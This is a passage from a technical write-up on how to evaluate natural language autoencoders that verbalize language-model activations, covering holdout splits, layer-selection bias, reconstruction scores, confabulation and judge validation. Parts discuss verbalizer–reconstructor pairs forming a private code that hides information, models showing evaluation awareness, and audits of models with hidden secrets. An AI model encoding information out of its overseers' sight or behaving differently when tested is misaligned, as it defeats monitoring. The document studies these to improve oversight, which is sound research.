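Assigning each document to training or holdout once for all layers, before extraction, takes no extra work and prevents leakage between NLAs trained for different layers. If the NLAs share nothing, the one for layer 24 isn't exposed to the documents used for layer 18. But a developer might start one layer's NLA from its neighbour's weights to save time, or use one NLA's descriptions to train the next, and either would leak information from those documents. A single split also allows a fair comparison between layers. With separate holdouts, a page held out from one NLA may have been used to train another.

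### Using the same items at every layer

Even if every document is new, testing each layer on different documents wastes most of the data. Suppose a verbalizer answers the same 200 questions from layer 18 and from layer 24:

| | Layer 24 right | Layer 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 right | 130 | 10 |
| Layer 18 wrong | 20 | 40 |

Layer 18 scores 70% and layer 24 scores 75%. The 170 questions on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference, so its uncertainty depends only on the 30 where they disagree. If $b$ and $c$ are the shares of questions that only one of the two layers gets right, the standard error of the difference is

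$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 0.10$, $c = 0.05$ and $n = 200$, the standard error is 2.7 points. If the two scores had come from two separate sets of 200 questions, it would be 4.5 points, and the developer would need about 2.7 times as many questions per layer to match the paired design.

Pairing works only if each item has the same document, token position, question wording and answer options at every layer, and counts toward the score at every layer. If a judge can't parse the answer from layer 9, that answer should count as wrong, because dropping the question at that layer alone would change the set. If someone later finds a faulty question, the tester should remove it from all layers, recalculate the old scores and give the holdout a new version number.

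SAE features can't be paired in this way, because each feature belongs to one layer. Li and colleagues used paired tests to compare explainers on the same held-out features, which is sound, but comparing layers would be much less precise. Their main explainer's score had a standard error of 0.9 over all 31 layers together. If scores vary about as much within a layer as they do overall, the standard error for one layer's 50 features is 0.9 × √31, or about 5 points. A plot of those scores would therefore go up and down from layer to layer even if the explainer were equally good at every layer.

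Grouping the layers can give steadier figures without more data. Li and colleagues divided the target model into four blocks of layers for a different task, predicting the effect of replacing activations in the model. Four groups of about 390 features would each have a standard error of about 1.8 points.

### How picking the best layer inflates the score

Suppose a verbalizer has a true accuracy of 0.70 at all 32 layers of a model, and the developer tests each layer on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is

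$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200}} = 0.032$$

Among 32 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors at different layers are independent, the best layer will therefore score about 0.70 + 2.07 × 0.032 = 0.77. A developer who reports that figure overstates the layer's performance by about seven points, and may also publish a theory to explain a difference that is only noise.

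The errors are rarely independent. When every layer gets the same questions, a hard question tends to be hard at all of them, so the scores rise and fall together. If every pair of layers has a correlation of $\rho$, the expected best score is approximately

$$0.70 + 2.07 \times 0.032 \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.75$, that is about 0.73, so the inflation falls by half. This is another reason to use the same items throughout, although some inflation remains.

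The remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and then run the test once:

1. Score every candidate layer on the validation documents.
2. Choose a layer, and record the choice before opening the test.
3. Report the test score of that layer as the headline result.
4. Publish the test scores of the other layers too, but don't change the choice.

In the example, the chosen layer might score 0.77 on validation, but its expected score on new test documents is its true score, 0.70. The fourth step gives readers the full curve that advocates of reporting every layer want, and keeps the headline figure free of selection bias.

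The validation set has to be large enough to detect a real difference between layers. Suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 0.76 and the other 31 each have 0.70. With 200 validation questions and independent errors, the better layer scores highest less than half of the time. With 2,000 questions, it almost always does. A small validation set may lead the developer to choose the wrong layer, though it won't bias the final score.

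The width of a peak in the curve is also a useful check, because activations at neighbouring layers are so similar that a real peak should extend over several of them. If layer 22 scores 77% while layers 21 and 23 score 70%, and the verbalizer was trained on all three, the higher score is most likely due to luck.

Choosing a different layer for each task creates more chances for a lucky result. In the extreme case, a question counts as correct if *any* layer yields the right answer. If each of 32 layers has an independent 5% chance of yielding it by luck, at least one will do so 81% of the time. A developer can publish a score calculated this way only as an upper limit on what a perfect choice of layer would achieve.

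### Why FVE is not comparable across layers

An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 at one layer doesn't necessarily describe its activations better than an NLA with an FVE of 0.6 at another. Reconstruction scores alone are therefore not enough to choose a layer, even though they can be computed without questions or labels.

Part of the problem is the denominator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before calculating errors. The average squared distance from the mean activation $\bar h$ is then

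$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2 = 1 - \lVert \bar h\rVert^2$$

When activations are scaled to length 1, a layer with a longer mean vector has less variance to explain, because its activations point in more similar directions. Suppose the mean has length 0.9 at one layer and 0.5 at another. The variances are then 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. If the reconstructions at both layers also have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to the originals, the mean squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.10 at both. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.10/0.19 = 0.47 at the first layer and 1 − 0.10/0.75 = 0.87 at the second.

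FVE should differ between these layers, because always predicting the mean direction would already do well at the first one. What remains after removing the mean also differs between layers. At an early layer, much of it may be the identity of the current word, which a verbalizer can convey by quoting that word. At a later layer, it may be a mixture of expectations about the rest of the text that would take a paragraph to describe. Neither FVE nor the floor-corrected cosine accounts for this difference, because both remove only the shared part.

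The reconstructors also differ in size. In a 36-layer model, the one for layer 9 has about a third as many layers as the one for layer 27, so a low FVE at layer 9 could come from a reconstructor that is too small to extract the information in the description. FVE also grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so two layers whose NLAs trained for different lengths of time would have different FVEs even if everything else were equal.

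The Claude NLAs illustrate that a higher FVE does not always mean more useful descriptions when the target models differ. All three NLAs read a layer at two-thirds depth and used the same training data, but their training budgets differed. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests of what the descriptions revealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that differences between the target models make this result hard to interpret, and the same caution applies when comparing layers.

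FVE is still useful for comparing two systems that reconstruct the same layer on the same items. The multilayer NLA and its single-layer baseline both reconstruct layer 24, so their FVEs can be compared even though the two systems take different inputs. For comparisons between layers, accuracy on a fixed set of questions is a better guide. If a developer also reports FVE by layer, each figure should come with its variance and the FVE of a reconstructor that reads only the last few tokens of the source text. A layer where the NLA barely beats that reconstructor is a poor choice, even if the NLA's FVE there is high.

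### A model results table

The figures below are invented. They describe one verbalizer trained on layers 9, 18 and 27 of a 36-layer model, with a separate reconstructor for each of those layers. Layer numbers count from 0. A judge answers a two-option question from each description, so guessing would score 50%. There are 500 validation questions and 2,000 test questions. Each question comes from a different document, and the same questions are used at every layer.

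| Layer | List entry | Depth | In training | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy, mismatched activation | Test difference from layer 18, with standard error | FVE | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 11% | No | 54.0% | 53.1% | 50.6% | −18.3 ± 1.3 | – | – |
| 9 | 10 | 25% | Yes | 64.2% | 63.0% | 50.2% | −8.4 ± 1.1 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 15 | 39% | No | 69.0% | 68.3% | 50.9% | −3.1 ± 0.9 | – | – |
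| **18 (chosen)** | 19 | 50% | Yes | 73.6% | **71.4%** | 50.4% | – | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 22 | 23 | 61% | No | 72.8% | 71.9% | 50.1% | +0.5 ± 0.8 | – | – |
| 27 | 28 | 75% | Yes | 70.4% | 69.7% | 50.7% | −1.7 ± 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The main result is 71.4%, the test score of layer 18, which had the best validation score. Layer 22 scored half a point higher on the test, but the developer doesn't switch to it, and the difference is smaller than its standard error anyway. Layer 27 has the highest FVE but lower accuracy than layer 18, so choosing by reconstruction would probably have produced a slightly worse system. The poor result at layer 4 is ambiguous because the verbalizer never trained there. All the standard errors come from a single training run, so they account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. A second run scored on the same 2,000 questions would show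 whether the order of the layers holds.

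## Choosing the score and stating its uncertainty

After fixing the layer and the test documents, a developer still has to choose a score. It can measure how well a reconstructor recovers the activation from a description, how much a reader learns from the description, or how many of the description's claims are true. These measures don't always rise together, so the choice of score can change which system looks best.

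### The case for reconstruction

Reconstruction is the easiest score to obtain because it needs no labels. An auditor can calculate it on the transcripts under investigation, which have no answer key. It also isn't limited to subjects that a tester thought to ask about.

The original NLA study gives some reason to trust FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests of informativeness on training checkpoints of three Claude NLAs. A grader used the descriptions to work out, for example, properties of the source text, how the text continued, or whether marks in a prompt pointed to the correct answers. Test scores generally rose with FVE.

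Some gains were small. Classification accuracy with the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86%, so the warm start had supplied nearly all of the ability before joint training began. The comparison is also weak evidence that FVE predicts informativeness, because anything that changes steadily during training will track FVE. Writing quality, for example, declined steadily in the same runs as FVE rose.

Reconstruction would be a poor score if the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code that only looked like English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. Dingeto made similar changes to descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and measured the floor-corrected cosine:

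| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words such as "the" masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The reconstructor seems to rely on the meaning of the content words, much like a human reader. But a score that changes little when a description is reworded may also change little when a single changed word makes the description false.

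### Better reconstruction, more false claims

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and tracked two kinds of fault. Assertion risk is the share of checkable claims that are confabulations. Writing defects are flaws such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition. They combined the two in a confabulation index:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

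Here $R$ is assertion risk, $D$ is the number of defects per description, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. The index correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

Half of this index concerns writing. If defects doubled and assertion risk stayed the same, the index would rise to 1.5 without one extra false claim. The correlations also come from successive checkpoints, which are far from independent. Still, assertion risk did rise along with the defects, and it was high in all four of the released NLAs that Lek and colleagues tested:

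| Target model | Assertion risk | Share of tokens in such claims | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

A description can be mostly unsupported and still useful. One source text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of the performer Jonn Hart. The NLA's description gave three different names, all invented, but a reader would still learn that the text was about somebody's real name.

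Researchers disagree about whether false claims become more common during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate for the Claude NLAs, while Lek and colleagues found an increase. In the experiment with the Carthage summaries, the share of plausible claims fell even with an ordinary teacher. The Claude NLAs may behave differently, but the results may also differ because each group used a different judge.

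None of them found the improvement one might expect from training on reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that was related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. A false claim on the right topic, such as the wrong king of the right dynasty, can therefore still earn some reward.

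Training on reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A description that correctly narrows these to the horizontal pair doesn't help the reconstructor make a better single guess, because the average of that pair is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. If the guess must have length 1, its expected squared error is 2 with or without the description.

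Flow-NLA, an alternative to the standard method, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. On Gemma-3-12B, assertion risk was 60.8% with Flow-NLA and 77.8% with the standard method. Classification accuracy was 83.8% with Flow-NLA and 84.2% with the standard method, so the classification test alone would have made the two systems look equal.

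### Tests that peak early

Usefulness isn't a single quantity either. The fall in historical-period scores while reconstruction improved was part of a wider pattern that Bazzani and Mossing found in 12 training runs, three for each of four NLA recipes. Every test improved sharply over the first 100 iterations, and then the tests diverged:

| Course after iteration 100 | Tests | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
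| Kept improving for most of training | Taboo words, planted concepts | Training rewards the information, and the NLA is still learning to report it |
| Stayed flat | Influence of a hint, age of a blog's author | The activations may contain little more |
| Declined | Methods for MATH problems, period of a book | The information does little for reconstruction, so other content replaces it |

A developer who averaged the tests into one figure might see little change and miss both the gains and the losses.

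Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizer checkpoints from four points in training into activation oracles. The checkpoint from the warm start sometimes beat those with joint training, so the checkpoint with the highest FVE was not reliably the best for this use.

The number of attempts also affects these scores. In the MATH test, the NLA writes five descriptions of each activation, and the item counts as correct if any of them mentions a plausible method. If each description had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the score would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An auditor who reads only one description would find a plausible method 20% of the time, so a report should give both the one-description and five-description scores.

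Training against false claims can make descriptions vague, as Bazzani and Mossing found when they penalised false claims throughout training. One source text came from a Korean language programme offering Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The penalised NLA described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is accurate but much less specific.

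Such caution raises claim accuracy, which is the share of correct claims among those judged correct or incorrect. A description with six correct claims out of ten scores 60%, while one with a single safe claim scores 100%, although the reader learns less from it. A developer should therefore also publish the average number of correct, specific claims per description. Supervising only the last 50 iterations worked better. Accuracy rose substantially and vagueness, as rated by Claude Opus 4.8, increased only from 3.2 to 3.6, though the NLA became less sensitive to planted concepts.

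### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction measures the wrong thing in principle. A good reconstruction proves that the text contained enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the text described it correctly, because FVE compares vectors and doesn't check the text's claims.

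*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a released NLA's own reconstructor to compare the NLA's descriptions of activations from 40 chat conversations with rival descriptions. A description won if its reconstruction was closer to the real activation. The NLA's description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2% (95% interval 47% to 73%) against rivals that differed in one claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark".

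The altered claims increased the reconstructor's error by an average of only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of another conversation. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim, increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claims did.

However, the experiment assumes that the original description was true. The NLA was trained on Qwen2.5-7B, and Lek and colleagues found an assertion risk of 92.6% for the released NLA on that model. If "trademark" was already wrong, "copyright" merely replaces one error with another, and even a perfect reconstructor would have no reason to prefer the original. Suppose a share $q$ of the altered claims was true to begin with. A reconstructor that always recognised the truth would win all of those comparisons and half of the rest:

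$$\text{win rate} = q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

With $q = 0.2$, the value is 60%, almost exactly the observed result. A better test would first check each original claim against the conversation and alter only the true ones.

Dingeto's audit, in which only about 2% of altered claims noticeably worsened the reconstruction, has a related limitation. Linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations with about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general topic. Many of the details were probably not in the activation, so the reconstruction couldn't have been a test of claims about them.

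Dingeto trained small models on template stories so that the right answers were known. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The NLA described Mia at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction still scored 0.94. Replacing "mirror" with another object made the score worse, so the reconstructor depended on a false word. The two models had developed a private code, as they did in all five standard runs.

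Dingeto then scored the descriptions with a second reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The stories are far simpler than real text, and the paraphrase results are evidence against the released NLA using a code based on particular words. But a second reconstructor is still a useful check, because a score that only the original reconstructor can achieve isn't evidence of readable information.

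### True of the text or true of the model

Most of these measurements compare claims with the source text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes truth about the input, truth about what can be determined from the activation, and truth about the whole computation that produced the activation. "The user asks about trademarks" is a claim about the input. "This activation records that the user asked about trademarks" is a claim about the activation, and it could be false even if the user did ask, because one vector doesn't store everything. "The model intends to refuse" is a claim about the computation, and the transcript may not show whether it is true.

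A claim can also be unsupported by the text but correct about the model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. A judge with only the prompt would probably have marked "the user is a Russian speaker" as unsupported, even though the model apparently represented the user that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language.

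Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation and predictions of later text from assertion risk, so it is not an error rate for claims about the model. A tester should report how many claims fall into each category, because a system could reduce its measured risk by making more claims that nobody can check.

Testing a claim about the model's computation requires an experiment on the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLA reports of evaluation awareness by comparing evaluations with ordinary use, steering the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and rewriting test prompts to be more realistic. Measured awareness mostly changed as they had predicted. It appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions.

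Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks these differences, but point out that it need not be a belief. A state that encoded only the artificial style of the prompt would respond in the same way. The objection is fair, since more realistic prompts differ in both style and what they imply. An experiment could separate style from implications by keeping the artificial style but giving the model good reason to think its answer would have real consequences.

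A transcript counted as aware if the grader flagged any of 50 descriptions, so the measured percentages are shares of transcripts with at least one flag, not probabilities that the model believes it is being tested. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake.

Interventions can provide stronger evidence by testing an explanation's predictions against the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", as the explanation predicted.

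An NLA allows a similar test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit therefore affected the choice, though Šekrst and Geld note that the edited state could represent the instructions rather than a belief about reward.

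### Checking the judge against people

Unless the answer is a fixed word or option, a score also depends on how well the judge grades. Testers usually check this by comparing the judge's grades with people's, as in the 97% agreement on evaluation awareness, but overall agreement can mislead. If only 5% of descriptions show awareness, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with people 95% of the time. A tester needs separate agreement rates for the claims that people consider true and those they consider false.

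Suppose people grade 200 claims and find 50 true and 150 false. The judge accepts 40 of the true claims and 15 of the false ones. It agrees with people on 87.5% of the claims, but its acceptance rates are $s = 0.80$ for true claims and $f = 0.10$ for false ones. If it accepts a share $m$ of the claims in a larger test, the estimated share that is true is

$$a = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

With $m = 0.40$, this gives 0.30/0.70, or 43%. The correction is uncertain because an acceptance rate based on 50 true claims has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The rates may also differ between systems if one system's false claims are more plausible than another's, so people should grade a sample from each system without knowing which one wrote it.

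Published checks of this kind are rare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their confabulation judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, as generally reliable but acknowledge that it sometimes makes mistakes. Lek and colleagues relied entirely on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and required it to quote the passage that supported or contradicted a claim. The quotes make mistakes easier to find but don't replace human grades. Without a shared and validated judge, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two groups' confabulation rates comes from the NLAs.

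The examples used to validate a judge should be as hard as the ones it will assess. In the experiment with one-claim rivals, a judge confirmed that each edit had changed the meaning. In validation, it had correctly classified 97.5% of identical pairs and every heavily corrupted pair, but the experiment required it to recognise changes as small as a single word.

Models that prepare test items need checking too. Dingeto compared two models that were supposed to change one claim and nothing else. One did so 99.3% of the time and the other only 68.4%. The faulty edits usually rewrote neighbouring text as well, which made the share of claims that mattered appear about seven times as large. Dingeto withdrew several earlier results that depended on such edits.

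### Counting independent results

Even with a perfect judge, a score would change if the developer chose different documents, different token positions or questions within them, or a different random seed for training. Sampling more of one of these doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the others.

Suppose a test has 1,000 documents with 10 positions each, and the judge marks each of the 10,000 descriptions right or wrong. Results from the same document tend to agree, because a verbalizer that misreads the subject at one token will often misread it at the next. Let each result have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two from the same document have correlation $\rho$. The sum of $m$ results from one document then has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, so the average over $D$ documents has variance

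$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Dm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The part in brackets is called the design effect. With 10 positions and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 10,000 results therefore give about as much precision as 1,800 independent ones. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 1.07 percentage points, compared with 0.46 if all 10,000 results were independent.

| Documents | Positions in each | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
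|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.45 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.07 points |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | 1.02 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.46 points |

Extra positions from the same document soon stop helping, so if new documents are easy to get, the developer should take one position from each. Bazzani and Mossing's claim-accuracy test does this with 1,000 documents. When a test needs several positions per document, the developer can avoid estimating $\rho$ by averaging the results within each document. With 1,000 documents, the standard error is then the standard deviation of the 1,000 averages divided by √1,000. A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, also works if it draws whole documents.

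Resampling conversations instead of treating comparisons as independent can change a conclusion. For one-claim rivals, resampling 35 conversations gave an interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The line-ups had room for 320 rivals, but 119 places stayed empty, leaving 201 comparisons. Treating these as independent would have given roughly 53% to 67%, which seems to rule out chance.

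Claims from the same description also form a cluster. Dingeto's estimate that 2.1% of 1,517 claims affected the reconstruction has a 95% interval of 1.5% to 2.9%. That interval is almost exactly what 1,517 independent claims would give, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

A claim about one released NLA requires only enough test documents, but a claim that one training recipe is better than another also has to allow for variation between training seeds. Suppose a new recipe beats the old one by 2, 5 and 8 points with three seeds. The mean gain is 5 points, with a standard error of 1.7. With only three values, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from about −2.5 to 12.5 points.

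Testing on more documents wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, three seeds contribute a standard error of 1.73. Combining this with the standard error of 1.07 from the documents gives √(1.73² + 1.07²), or 2.03, and an unlimited number of documents would only reduce the total to 1.73. Bazzani and Mossing's intervals come from resampling test items around a three-seed mean, so they leave out variation between seeds. But they plot each seed's result, which lets readers judge the spread.

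### Which score predicts a useful audit

None of these studies compares NLAs with different scores in full audits, so we don't know which score an auditor should care about most. A direct test would need many NLAs for the same model and layer. Developers would measure each one's FVE, usefulness and claim accuracy on the same held-out documents. They would then have the same auditing agent use each NLA to investigate several model organisms with different secrets, and compare its success with that of an agent without an NLA.

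The number of separately trained NLAs would limit how precisely such a study could estimate the correlation between claim accuracy and audit success. A correlation of 0.5 across 12 NLAs would have a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.83. With 40 NLAs, the interval would narrow to 0.22 to 0.70, but few groups could afford to train that many.

Comparing NLAs that differ mainly in one score takes fewer resources. Flow-NLA and the standard method have similar usefulness scores but very different assertion risks. If auditors found more secrets with Flow-NLA across several seeds, that would be good evidence that false claims matter even when test scores are equal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention another suitable pair from informal experiments, in which removing a logarithm from the reward formula made descriptions much clearer at the same FVE.

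False details may hardly affect the success rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to look for themes that recur across tokens and to confirm them by other means, which should filter out many false details. But false details might still waste the auditor's time or lead it to accuse models that have no secrets. The study should therefore include some models without secrets, and record how many false leads the auditor follows as well as how many secrets it finds.
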